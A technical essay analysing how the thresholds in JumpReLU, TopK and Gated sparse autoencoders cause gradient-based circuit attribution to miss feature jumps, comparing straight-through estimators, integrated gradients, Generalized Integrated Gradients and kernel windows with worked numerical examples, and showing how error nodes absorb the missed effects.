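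Marks and colleagues used ReLU SAEs on Pythia-70M, but their results on the larger Gemma-2-2B use Google's JumpReLU SAEs, so the full jump can affect those edge scores. Their main test of a circuit replaces every node outside it with that node's average value and measures how much of the model's performance remains. By this test, about 100 nodes account for most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. A circuit with the right nodes but missing edges would get the same result as a complete one, so the test would not detect edges lost because of the jump. Kharlapenko and colleagues likewise don't test their circuits by fully ablating edges.

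With a single prompt and ablation, the problem is harder to notice. Suppose u is active and holds v's score below the threshold, so that ablating u would switch v on. The node score of v is correctly zero, because v is off and ablating it would do nothing, but the edge score from u to v is also zero, which is wrong. Kharlapenko and colleagues consider edges only into the features with the highest node scores in each layer, so they would not normally consider an edge into v. The graph then omits v, and readers see no unexplained node that would prompt them to look closer.

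### Four set-ups compared

Researchers compute gradients with SAEs in four settings: when scoring nodes, when scoring edges, when running the model on reconstructions alone, and when following an effect through several SAEs in a row.

| Set-up | Derivative it needs | Where the jump enters |
|---|---|---|
| Node score, from a feature to the output | Metric with respect to the coefficient | Nowhere, if later SAEs are absent or the gradient is copied past them |
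| Edge into a feature | Later coefficient with respect to an earlier one | At the later feature's encoder |
| Model run on reconstructions, without the error | Metric with respect to the coefficient, through all later SAEs | At every later SAE |
| Chain through several SAEs | Product of the derivatives along the chain | At every feature after the first |

When the model runs on reconstructions, the later layers receive x̂ instead of x. No error term offsets the jump when a feature switches on, so the jump reaches the output. Copying the gradient past the SAE would no longer be exact, because the SAE no longer returns its input. In the example with the teachers, if u can affect the metric only through v, the true effect of patching u is 0.8, but its node score is zero because the gradient has to pass through v's encoder. With the error term included, u would have the same score as in the original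 model. Only the features of the last SAE before the output have node scores whose gradients don't pass through a jump.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, uses this arrangement with four SAEs spaced about ten layers apart in the residual stream. It drops the error, arguing that error nodes carry information that no feature represents. A worse SAE puts more information into them, which can make its circuits look better because they need fewer features. But when the error is dropped, reconstruction errors add up from one SAE to the next. The method uses few SAEs so that it can scale to large models, and the report credits this small number and a better search algorithm for circuits that perform well without error nodes.

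In that report, learning a mask that selects features as a group gave smaller and more faithful circuits than gradient-based scores did. On a task of looking up keys in Python dictionaries, the gradient-based circuits recovered less than half of the model's performance. The report's explanation is that scoring features one at a time ignores how they work together. Missing the jumps could also have hurt the gradient scores, but optimising the mask presumably required gradients through the same later SAEs, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

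A chain's score is the product of the derivatives along a path, for example from u to v, from v to a third feature, and from that feature to the output. If any feature after the first is inactive, the product is zero. Suppose each feature that carries an effect on the patched prompt has an independent 80 percent chance of being active on the clean one. Then a chain with three such features after its starting point has a nonzero score about 51 percent of the time.

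*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) builds chains of this kind. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLP's output from its input using sparse features, and then isolates a circuit in one backward pass. For a given input, the paths through attention outputs and transcoders form a strictly linear graph, so it can divide an active feature's score exactly among the upstream features that produced it, without a linear approximation. But the graph is linear only for the features active on that input, and an intervention can change which features are active.

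## Can a straight-through estimator supply the missing gradient?

A straight-through estimator (STE) keeps a hard function in the forward pass but replaces its derivative in the backward pass with a substitute called a pseudo-derivative. JumpReLU SAEs rely on STEs to train their thresholds, because ordinary gradients can't. A pseudo-derivative can be nonzero where the ordinary derivative doesn't account for a jump, so it could also supply a gradient for attribution. That gradient may not be accurate enough, though, because training averages the pseudo-derivative over many inputs and steps, while an attribution score usually has to be right for one intervention on one input.

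### The original estimator

Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the straight-through estimator (STE) in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They studied neurons that output 1 or 0, with a probability that depends on the neuron's score. The derivative of such an output is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation can't train the weights that produce the score. In the backward pass, the STE treats the hard threshold as the identity function, which has a slope of 1, so the gradient at the neuron's output passes unchanged to its score.

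Bengio and colleagues call the straight-through estimator (STE) "clearly a biased estimator", meaning that it is wrong even on average. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, where the probability is a sigmoid of the neuron's score, and an output of 1 raises the loss by 2. A small increase h in the score raises the probability by about 0.3 × 0.7 × h, so the true slope of the average loss is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the loss is linear in the output, the STE gives 2, nearly five times the true slope. According to the paper, the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of such neurons but may have the wrong sign once the gradient passes through several layers.

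Multiplying the gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, here 0.21, would correct its size in this example. Bengio and colleagues tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 2,000 neurons acting as switches. The network trained worse than it did with the plain identity rule, which gave the lowest test error of all the methods they compared, 1.39 percent. An optimiser only needs a direction that tends to reduce the loss, because it computes a new gradient after each small step. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that the gradient has the right size for attribution, where the size is the reported result.

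### How JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active feature. The threshold θ affects this loss only by switching features on or off. On almost every input, a tiny change in θ doesn't switch any feature, so the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is zero.

The average loss over many inputs does have a slope. Suppose a feature's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising its threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 switches it off on 1 percent of inputs, so the average number of active features falls by 0.01. This average falls steadily, with a slope of −1, even though the count on each input drops in a single step.

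To estimate such slopes, Rajamanoharan and colleagues define two pseudo-derivatives with respect to the threshold:

- for the coefficient: −(θ/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)
- for the count of active features: −(1/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)

The kernel K determines which scores count as near the threshold. They use a rectangle, which is 1 if its input lies between −½ and ½ and 0 otherwise. The bandwidth ε is the width of the window around the threshold. They set it to 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to have a mean squared length of 1. A rectangle of width ε and height 1/ε thus replaces the Dirac delta's infinitely narrow spike. Both expressions are negative because raising a threshold can only switch a feature off, and the first contains θ because that is the height of the jump.

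In the example with evenly spread scores, a window 0.001 wide contains one input in 1,000. The count's pseudo-derivative is −1,000 on that input and 0 on the other 999, so it averages −1, which is correct.

For the full loss, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the true slope:

slope of the average loss = (average of Iᵢ when zᵢ = θᵢ, minus λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ · (x − x̂)

Iᵢ is how much the squared error would rise if feature i switched off when its score was right at the threshold. (The formula is exact only if x̂ includes the feature at half its coefficient, midway between on and off.) Subtracting λ accounts for the penalty that switching the feature off would remove. The last term, pᵢ(θᵢ), is the probability density of the feature's scores at the threshold. If scores rarely fall there, moving the threshold has little effect.

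When Iᵢ is larger than λ on average, the feature reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. The slope is then positive, so gradient descent lowers the threshold and the feature becomes active more often. When Iᵢ is smaller, the threshold rises. If the score always equals the best coefficient for the feature, Iᵢ is θ² at the threshold, so θ settles at √λ, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 0.25.

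The training code can't compute this slope exactly, but it can estimate it from a batch of N inputs:

estimated slope = (1/(Nε)) × the sum over the batch of (Iᵢ − λ) × K((zᵢ − θᵢ)/ε)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that automatic differentiation returns exactly this quantity if it uses the two pseudo-derivatives. The formula is a form of kernel density estimation, which estimates how common a value is by counting the data points near it. Their batches have 4,096 inputs, so about four per batch would fall in the window if the scores were evenly spread. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier, and a wider one biases it by including inputs on which the feature isn't close to switching. The shape of the kernel matters little, since triangular and Gaussian kernels gave similar SAEs.

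### Why the proof doesn't cover attribution

The proof concerns an average over inputs whose scores fall on both sides of the threshold, but attribution for one prompt uses a single input, with one score. In the example with evenly spread scores, that score has a 99.9 percent chance of falling outside the window, where the pseudo-derivative adds nothing. In the other 0.1 percent of cases, the pseudo-derivative adds a very steep slope.

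Training also needs only the effect of a tiny change in the threshold, because each step is small. But ablation and patching often make large changes. The gradient at the starting point is the same whether or not such a change pushes a later feature across its threshold.

The pseudo-derivatives also describe changes in the threshold, while attribution needs the effect of a change in the encoder score. Rajamanoharan and colleagues keep the ordinary derivative for the score, and their code comments: "We don't apply STE to x input". Someone who wanted an STE for attribution would have to adapt the method. Raising the score has the same effect on switching as lowering the threshold, so the natural adaptation reverses the sign of the coefficient's pseudo-derivative and adds the ordinary slope:

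slope in the score = H(z − θ) + (θ/ε) × K((z − θ)/ε)

The straight-through estimator is the weak derivative of JumpReLU with a rectangle in place of the spike. It is reasonable, but the proof about average loss doesn't show that the estimator predicts the effect of an intervention.

STEs do help with single inputs in adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to the input that makes a model fail. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list defeating defences against such attacks among the uses of STEs. But an attacker can run the model after each step to check whether the attack is working, so a bad gradient wastes a step instead of becoming the final answer. The pass-through gradient that Marks and colleagues use in sparse feature circuits copies a gradient past a discontinuity, as an STE does, but it is exact because the error term offsets every jump.

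### Two versions at a threshold of 0.5

The table compares the ordinary derivative with two possible STEs for a JumpReLU feature with θ = 0.5. The identity rule gives every score a slope of 1, whether or not the feature is active. The narrow kernel uses the adapted formula with a bandwidth of 0.001. Each prediction is the slope at the starting score times the change in the score.

| Score | True change | Ordinary derivative | Identity rule | Narrow kernel |
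|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.4999 to 0.6999 | +0.6999 | 0 | +0.2 | +100 |
| 0.4999 to 0.2999 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −100 |

The identity rule ignores where the threshold is, so it makes the same prediction for the first two moves, although one switches the feature on and the other does nothing. When a feature switches on, the prediction falls short by exactly the starting score, 0.4 in the first row. It would be right for a feature that started at zero and too high for one that started below zero.

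The narrow kernel, by contrast, misses the jump at a score of 0.4 because its window runs only from 0.4995 to 0.5005. At 0.5 its slope is about 500, which is accurate if the score rises by about 0.001 but far too large if it rises by 0.2. Summing its slope along the whole path from 0.4 to 0.6 would include the jump, but a single gradient uses only the slope at the start.

A wider window avoids the huge predictions but makes the kernel behave more like the identity rule. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains a JumpReLU baseline with a bandwidth of 1.0. With θ = 0.5, that window would run from 0 to 1, and the kernel would add a slope of 0.5 throughout. The predictions for the first two rows would then both be +0.1.

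Matching the bandwidth to the size of the move helps only sometimes. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the predicted change for a rise from 0.41 to 0.61 is 0.5, fairly close to the true change of 0.61. But for a fall from 0.41 to 0.21, the predicted change is −0.5, while the true change is zero.

The kernel gets the jump right on average over many starting scores. Suppose the scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an intervention raises each by 0.2. The feature switches on for the 20 percent of inputs that start between 0.3 and 0.5, so jumps of 0.5 add 0.1 to the average coefficient. The narrow kernel predicts a jump of 100 for 0.1 percent of inputs, which also averages 0.1. The wide kernel, with a bandwidth of 1.0, predicts a jump of 0.1 for every input. Both averages are correct, but the narrow kernel is wrong for every input on which the feature switches on, and the wide kernel is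 wrong for every input, because the true jump is always 0 or 0.5.

In principle, a researcher could use this to estimate an average effect over many prompts. The narrow window would need a very large sample, since 100 prompts would have about a 90 percent chance of none of them falling inside it. A wider window would need fewer prompts but would introduce bias wherever the scores aren't evenly spread. The averages also match only because every score in the example moves by the same amount. In a real model, the size of the move and the effect of the later feature vary from prompt to prompt, and either may be related to how close the score is to its threshold.

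### The identity rule as a screening tool

The identity rule might still help researchers choose candidates for exact interventions. In the earlier example with "The teacher" and "The teachers", the ordinary edge score from the plural-noun feature u to the plural-verb feature v was zero, while the true effect was 0.8. The identity rule gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6, which would make the edge a candidate again. If the rule overestimated another edge, the only consequence would be an unnecessary run of the model.

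However, the identity rule produces many overestimates. If u rose to 0.5 instead of 2, v's score would reach only 0.7, below its threshold of 1, so the true effect would be zero, but the rule would still predict 0.15. The rule also gives every inactive feature a nonzero slope, and the public SAEs for Pythia-70M have 32,752 inactive features at each position. If an intervention moved each of their scores by 0.01 and none reached the cutoff, their coefficients would not change. The vector of predicted changes would have a length of about 1.8, more than three times a jump of 0.5.

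Competition between features under TopK adds another error. In the earlier example with three scores, raising the third by 0.04 changed the coefficients by (0, −0.52, +0.54). The identity rule predicts (0, 0, +0.04), which understates the third feature's gain and omits the second feature's loss. It omits the loss because it treats each coefficient as a function of its own score alone.

### Pseudo-derivatives in later training recipes

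Training results offer some evidence on whether a pseudo-derivative for the encoder score is useful. In the original JumpReLU SAE experiments, adding pseudo-derivatives for other parameters worked less well than using them only for the threshold. Others have kept this design, including O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), who trained SAEs on medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon* with the same two threshold formulas and the same bandwidth of 0.001.

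Anthropic's recipe is harder to classify. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) write in *Circuits Updates* that they let the gradient flow through the STE to all of the SAE's parameters, not only the thresholds. Yet the derivative they give for the score is the ordinary one, 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The penalty may explain the apparent conflict. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active features, which gives the encoder no gradient, so the encoder learns only to reconstruct. Conerly and colleagues instead apply a tanh function to each coefficient, scaled by the length of its decoder vector. Tanh rises smoothly from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty on an active feature gives the encoder a gradient through the ordinary derivative.

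They also add a much smaller penalty on features that don't activate, which gives those features a gradient and leaves fewer of them permanently inactive. That gradient pushes unused features to activate, but it doesn't estimate how their activation would change the model's output.

Anthropic uses a bandwidth of 2, but much of the difference from 0.001 comes from scaling activation vectors to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, that length is 64. If the encoder rows have similar lengths in both recipes, the window is about 30 times as wide as the original, rather than 2,000 times. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, reports that the original recipe needed about 2 billion tokens of training and often looked broken for the first billion, while Anthropic's responded promptly to changes in the penalty. The wider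 window might contribute to this difference, since it lets more inputs affect each threshold, but the recipes also differ in their penalties and starting values.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team at Anthropic, used this kind of training for transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* but chose a different derivative for attribution. They note that the STE for JumpReLU has nonzero gradients on inactive features. This doesn't show that the encoder receives a pseudo-gradient, because the threshold's own pseudo-derivative is nonzero in a window that extends below the threshold. To measure the influence of one feature on another, they take the ordinary derivative of the later feature's encoder score before the threshold applies, so the calculation uses no pseudo-derivative.

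### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have computed attribution scores with a straight-through gradient at an SAE's threshold and compared them with exact interventions. Li's main experiments compare several predictions of coefficient changes with the true changes, but none of the predictions uses a straight-through estimator.

The closest test concerns a different kind of selection. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns a score for each component of a model, such as an attention head. Each training step largely preserves the highest-scoring components and moves the rest toward their values on another prompt. The number of components to preserve varies at random, so the scores gradually come to rank the components by importance. The standard version uses a smooth selection rule, which can partly preserve a component.

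Arora and colleagues also tried a hard top-k rule in the forward pass with the identity rule in the backward pass. They prove that the gradient for each component's score then equals its attribution patching estimate on the partly patched model. The identity rule therefore adds no information about which components are close to the cutoff.

In their experiments, using the smooth rule in both passes worked best overall. The hard rule with the identity gradient produced what they call pathological rankings on one task, in which the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B has to complete a sentence with the right name. The hard rule with a smooth pseudo-derivative failed on the same task, so the identity gradient can't be the only cause. They tested the rankings against interventions by patching components and running the model. But the cutoff in their method determines which components to patch, whereas an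 SAE's threshold is part of the computation that the attribution score has to describe.

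## Do interpolated gradients recover the jump?

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. If an intervention moves a feature across its threshold, the average includes slopes from both sides of the threshold. This corrects the errors from using a single gradient on curves and kinks. IG still misses the jump, because the jump happens at a single point and isn't part of the slope on either side.

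### Averaging along a path

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced IG in 2017 to measure how much each input of a network, such as each pixel of an image, contributed to its output. Suppose the inputs move in a straight line from a to b, and F is the output. As Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, define it, the score of input i is

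IGᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line)

For a single coefficient, this is the attribution patching formula with the average slope in place of the starting slope. A computer can only average the slope at a finite number of points, and Lundstrom and colleagues cite a recommendation of 20 to 300 gradients.

Averaging the slopes works well on a smooth curve. In the earlier example with the metric ln(1 + eᶠ), ablating f from 1 to 0 changed the metric by −0.620, and the estimate from the starting slope was off by 18 percent. The slopes at f = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 average 0.609, so IG with these ten points gives −0.609, an error of 2 percent. With enough points, the estimate gets arbitrarily close to −0.620.

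IG is appealing largely because it satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores of all the inputs add up to F(b) − F(a), the change in the output. If only one input changes, its score therefore equals the effect of the intervention. Lundstrom and colleagues derive completeness from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, under which integrating the gradient along a path gives the total change in the function.

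*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) points out that that theorem requires a continuously differentiable function, which rules out networks with ReLU or max pooling. In practice, the average slope still gives the correct change in the function if the path merely crosses a kink. The slope is undefined only at one point, which has no weight in the average, and the function is continuous there. For ReLU(z − 0.5) on the path from 0.4 to 0.6, the slope is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.2 gives the true change of 0.1. At a jump, however, the function changes by a finite amount at the very point that the average leaves out, so the average misses that change.

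### The shortfall equals the threshold

JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 has the same slopes as ReLU(z − 0.5), so IG gives 0.1 for it too, but the true change is 0.6. In general, if the score rises from below the threshold θ to a value b above it, the true change is b but IG gives b − θ, so it misses the jump of θ.

More sample points do not help. With ten points from 0.42 to 0.60, spaced 0.02 apart, five lie above the threshold and have a slope of 1, one lies exactly on it and gets a slope of 0 by convention, and four lie below and also have a slope of 0. The average slope is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.1. With 1,000 points spaced evenly in the same way, 500 lie above the threshold and the estimate is still 0.1. Extra points locate the threshold more precisely but do not show the height of the jump.

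The table compares IG with the starting gradient for several moves.

| Score | True change | Starting gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.4 to 5 | +5 | 0 | +4.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 to 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

IG improves greatly on the starting gradient when a feature switches on and ends far above its threshold. In the second row, IG misses 10 percent of the change, while the starting gradient misses all of it. In the first row, where the feature ends just above the threshold, IG misses 83 percent.

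When a feature switches off, IG does worse than the starting gradient in both rows, because the starting gradient's kink error offsets some or all of the missing jump and IG removes that error. But IG gives the same size of estimate in both directions, so the result no longer depends on which of two prompts a researcher starts from.

The same thing happens to the edge between the plural-noun feature u and the plural-verb feature v. As u rises from 0 to 2, v's score rises from 0.4 to 1.6, reaching its threshold of 1 when u = 1. The slope of v with respect to u is 0 before that point and 0.6 after it, so the average is 0.3. The metric rises by 0.5 per unit of v, so the IG edge score is 0.5 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.3, compared with an ordinary score of 0 and a true effect of 0.8. The edge would now appear in the graph, but at less than half its real strength. With the prompts swapped, IG gives −0.3, which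 is further from the true effect of −0.8 than the ordinary score of −0.6.

Under TopK, IG misses a jump the size of the cutoff in two coefficients, the one that enters the top k and the one that leaves. In the earlier example with k = 2 and scores of 1.0, 0.52 and 0.50, raising the third score to 0.54 moves it past the second score at the midpoint of the path. IG gives +0.02 for the third coefficient and 0 for the second, but the true changes are +0.54 and −0.52.

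The gate in a Gated SAE is the extreme case because it is a step function with zero slope on either side of the jump, so IG assigns the gate's score no effect. This violates the sensitivity axiom, which requires an input to receive nonzero attribution if changing that input alone changes the output. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, the original argument for IG was partly that rival methods violate this axiom.

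### The dispute over dense sampling

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced Gated SAEs, warned that the discontinuity causes trouble for methods such as IG that "discretely approximate a path integral". They named the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues as a case where researchers apply IG to SAEs. In their limitations section, they also considered whether a more flexible encoder might overfit, given that language models themselves contain no step functions, but they saw no evidence of this.

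Sam Marks, that work's first author, questioned the warning when he commented on the forum post announcing Rajamanoharan and colleagues' paper. He thought IG should handle a discontinuity well because, with enough intermediate points, some would fall close to the jump on both sides and the error would be small. He expected attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, to do worse, though perhaps not much worse than with an ordinary ReLU.

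Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Gated SAE paper, replied that both methods probably break down, but said the maths still needed working through. Nanda wrote that "the fundamental problem is that the discontinuity is invisible to IG", since IG uses only derivatives. A ReLU and a JumpReLU with matching slopes would get the same IG scores, but activation patching would distinguish them. Marks agreed at once.

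The arithmetic supports Nanda. Marks may have objected because the paper's phrase "discretely approximate" suggests that the error comes from using a finite number of points, but the exact integral has the same error. Marks's side remark about attribution patching also fails on the path from 0.4 to 0.6, where a single gradient has an error of 0.6 with JumpReLU and 0.1 with the matching ReLU. Sampling close to the jump on both sides is still a sound idea if one samples the metric itself and not its slope, because the difference between the two values is the jump.

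### IG in sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues had adopted IG for a different reason. It was significantly more accurate than attribution patching in the first layer's MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers, where attribution patching gave underestimates. They average ten gradients, one at the node's patched value and nine on the way back to its clean value.

IG takes more compute than attribution patching. It moves a node along its path, which changes everything downstream, so a researcher can't treat two nodes together if one depends on the other. The extra compute grows with the number of steps and the number of stages the model must run one after another.

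The evidence for the improvement comes from an earlier version of the paper, which covered only Pythia-70M. In that version, Marks and colleagues plotted estimated against exact effects for 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Each point was one feature or error node at one token position. The SAEs used ReLU, so no coefficient could jump. The better fit therefore shows that averaging helps with the model's own curves and flat regions, but not whether it helps with thresholds.

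These node scores would not show whether interpolated gradients recover the jump, even with the JumpReLU SAEs they later used on Gemma-2-2B. The path for a node score varies the coefficient, not the encoder score, and the gradient bypasses the encoders of later SAEs. Completeness therefore holds for a node score as accurately as the ten points allow.

An edge score does pass through an encoder. The edge formula in the earlier version takes both derivatives at the clean values, so even IG's partial repair doesn't apply to the edges.

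### Adding the jumps back

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends IG to include jumps. The method came from work on loan underwriting at ZestFinance, where US rules require lenders to explain decisions based on a model. Many of these models contain decision trees, whose output is constant until an input such as income passes a split point and then jumps to a new value. A tree's gradient is zero wherever it exists, so ordinary IG can't explain the tree's output.

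Their method, GIG, works in three steps:

1. List the boundaries at which the function can jump, and find where the straight path crosses them.
2. Apply ordinary IG to the continuous part of the change.
3. At each crossing, subtract the function's value just before from its value just after, and add the difference to the scores of the inputs responsible.

On the path from 0.4 to 0.6, the second step gives 0.1. The coefficient is 0 just before the crossing and 0.5 just after, so the third step adds 0.5. This brings the total to 0.6, which is the true value.

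With several inputs, each jump has to be divided among them. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp and applying IG doesn't settle the shares, because ramps of different shapes give different ones. If the boundary depends on only one input, as in a decision tree, Merrill and colleagues assign the whole jump to that input. If the path hits several such boundaries at the same point, they derive the shares from axioms. These require, for example, that reversing the path reverses every score, that an input that didn't change gets nothing, and that the function's values away from the path don't matter. They prove that only one way of dividing the jump satisfies all the axioms.

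That uniqueness is less secure than the total because it builds on earlier results that IG is unique for smooth functions. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the best-known uniqueness claim for IG in deep learning relied on a theorem about functions that never decrease, which doesn't cover neural networks, and that the claim needs a further axiom.

The proof also only partly covers SAEs. If the inputs are the encoder scores of a JumpReLU SAE, each boundary depends on one score, as the theorem requires. A TopK boundary depends on two, since one feature replaces another where their scores are equal. Researchers also usually want to credit features in an earlier layer, and many of these affect the same score, so a boundary can depend on many inputs. When a boundary depends on several inputs, Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing the jump among them according to the direction perpendicular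 to the boundary, but their proof doesn't cover this case.

Suppose two upstream features both rise from 0 to 2. The first adds 0.4 to v's score per unit and the second adds 0.2, so v's score again goes from 0.4 to 1.6 and crosses its threshold halfway. Ordinary IG attributes 0.2 to the first feature and 0.1 to the second. The jump in v adds 0.5 to the metric, which the perpendicular rule splits two to one between them. The totals are about 0.53 and 0.27, which add up to the true joint effect of 0.8.

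Neither number predicts the effect of patching one feature alone. Patching only the first feature brings v's score to 1.2, for an effect of 0.6. Patching only the second brings it to 0.8, which leaves v off, so the effect is zero. Complete attribution scores divide a joint change among the features, and they match an exact intervention only when a single feature moves.

To use the method on a language model, a researcher needs the point where each later feature switches and the metric's value on either side of it. A decision tree lists its split points, but in a language model the researcher has to search for them, because attention, normalisation and MLPs lie between the earlier feature and the later threshold. Running the model at the midpoint of the path shows which half contains the crossing, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the path. Many features may switch, each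 at its own point, and the search could miss a feature that switches on and off again between two sampled points.

Interpolating gradients is unnecessary for finding one feature's total effect on the metric, because a single forward pass at the end of the path gives the exact answer. The method is useful only when the aim is to divide an effect, either among the upstream features that caused it or among the downstream features that carried it. A researcher who only wants to predict the later coefficients can more simply estimate the later encoder scores and then reapply the selection rule.

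### Spreading the jump over a window

A kernel pseudo-derivative, like the one used to train JumpReLU thresholds, can restore the missing jump without a search. The version adapted for attribution adds a slope of θ/ε inside a window of width ε around the threshold. It gave either nothing or a far too large prediction when evaluated at a single starting point. It gives the correct total under certain conditions when averaged along a path. This result comes from a mathematical derivation, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on an SAE.

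With θ = 0.5 and a window 0.05 wide, from 0.475 to 0.525, the extra slope inside the window is 0.5/0.05 = 10. A path from 0.4 to 0.6 crosses the whole window, so the extra slope adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The ordinary slope adds 0.1, for a total of exactly 0.6. The width doesn't matter as long as the whole window lies on the path, because a narrower window has a proportionately steeper extra slope.

With a finite number of points, the width matters a lot. The "centred" points in the table are the midpoints of equal segments of the path, and the "shifted" points range from 0.42 to 0.60.

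| Window width | Sample points | Points inside the window | Estimate (truth: 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No kernel | Any large number | – | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 10, centred | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 10, shifted | 3 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 40, centred | 10 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 10, centred | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 10, shifted | 1 | 10.1 |

Ten points are 0.02 apart, so a window of 0.05 holds two or three of them when an accurate estimate would need 2.5, and the result is slightly off. Ten points usually all miss a window of 0.001, the width that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use in training. If one lands inside, it has a slope of about 500 and counts for a tenth of the path, so it adds 10 to the estimate. A researcher would need about 200 points to be sure of placing one in the window.

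Wide windows are easier to sample, but the kernel in effect replaces the jump with a ramp as wide as the window. The ramp matches JumpReLU only outside the window. If the score rises from 0.4 to 0.49, the feature stays off, but the estimate is 0.15 because the path has entered the window of width 0.05. A reliable attribution would be most useful for features that end close to their thresholds, but these features get partial credit even though the jump either happens in full or not at all.

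The method has a further weakness when SAE features form chains. Suppose v feeds a third feature, w, whose score is 0.8 times v's coefficient and whose threshold is 0.5. When v switches on, its coefficient jumps from 0 to 1, so w's score jumps from 0 to 0.8 and w switches on as well. No point on the path gives w a score near 0.5, so none falls in w's window. The slope of w with respect to v is 0 in the lower half of v's window and 0.8 in the upper half. The estimate for this jump is therefore 0.4, half of the true 0.8.

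Generalized Integrated Gradients avoids this error because the value of w just after the crossing already includes w's own jump. The kernel method can avoid it too if the forward pass also uses the ramp while the score moves along the path. Then v's coefficient rises through every value from 0 to 1, and w's score passes through its window. But if both windows are 0.05 wide, w's score is inside its window for only about 0.003 of the 1.2 that v's score travels, so the method needs nearly 400 sample points to place even one there.

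## What do error nodes absorb?

When a feature switches on, the SAE's reconstruction jumps but the activation vector doesn't, so the difference between them, the error, must jump too. The effects that gradient attribution misses at a threshold therefore remain in the model and pass through the error node, mixed with everything the SAE never learned to represent.

### A feature just below its threshold

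Suppose a feature's direction d has length 1 and is orthogonal to the other features' directions. The activation vector contains 0.49d, and the encoder correctly gives the feature a score of 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the coefficient is zero, so all of 0.49d goes into the error.

Training encourages this omission. A penalty of 0.25 per active feature leads to a threshold of 0.5, as derived earlier. Leaving the feature out adds 0.49² = 0.24 to the squared error but saves the 0.25 penalty. Omitting fifty other features with 0.1 units each would add another 0.5 to the squared error, more than twice as much as omitting the feature that nearly switched on.

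But a score just below the threshold doesn't prove that the error contains the feature, because overlap with other features' directions can produce the same score. Encoder scores are often somewhat positive when a concept is absent, which is one reason for having a threshold. If the 0.49 came from such overlap, the activation vector might contain none of this feature, and the threshold would have removed a false positive.

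### How a small effect splits

Suppose an earlier node u rises by a small amount h, which moves the later activation vector by h × r. If no feature sits exactly at its threshold, a small enough h switches nothing on or off. Each active coefficient fᵢ then changes by h × (wᵢ · r), where wᵢ is its encoder row, and the inactive ones stay at zero. Per unit of u, the reconstruction therefore changes by

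s = (w₁ · r)d₁ + (w₂ · r)d₂ + …, summed over active features only

Since the error is x − x̂, it changes by r − s. Taking the dot product with g, the gradient of the metric with respect to x, gives

g · r = g · s + g · (r − s)

The left side is the total effect of u through this activation vector. The first term on the right is the part that passes through active features, which is a sum of one edge per feature, (g · dᵢ)(wᵢ · r). The second term is the edge through the error node. The split is exact because it adds and subtracts the same quantity, so it holds for any selection rule and any SAE, good or bad. If no feature were active, the entire effect would go through the error node.

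Inactive features have no term, so any change u makes along their directions goes into the remainder. In the earlier example with "The teacher" and "The teachers", the plural-noun feature u raised the score of the plural-verb feature v from 0.4 to 1.6, past its threshold of 1. Suppose that u changes the later vector only along v's direction, that v's score correctly measures how much of that direction is present, and that the metric rises by 0.5 per unit.

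| Route from u to the metric | First-order estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through v | 0 | +0.8 |
| Through the error node | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Total | +0.6 | +0.6 |

In the exact column, v's coefficient rises from 0 to 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the metric. The error loses the 0.4 units of v's direction it started with, which subtracts 0.2. The first-order method gives the correct total but the wrong contribution for each route. A researcher reading these edges would conclude that u acts through something the SAE failed to learn, when it acts through v, a feature the SAE has.

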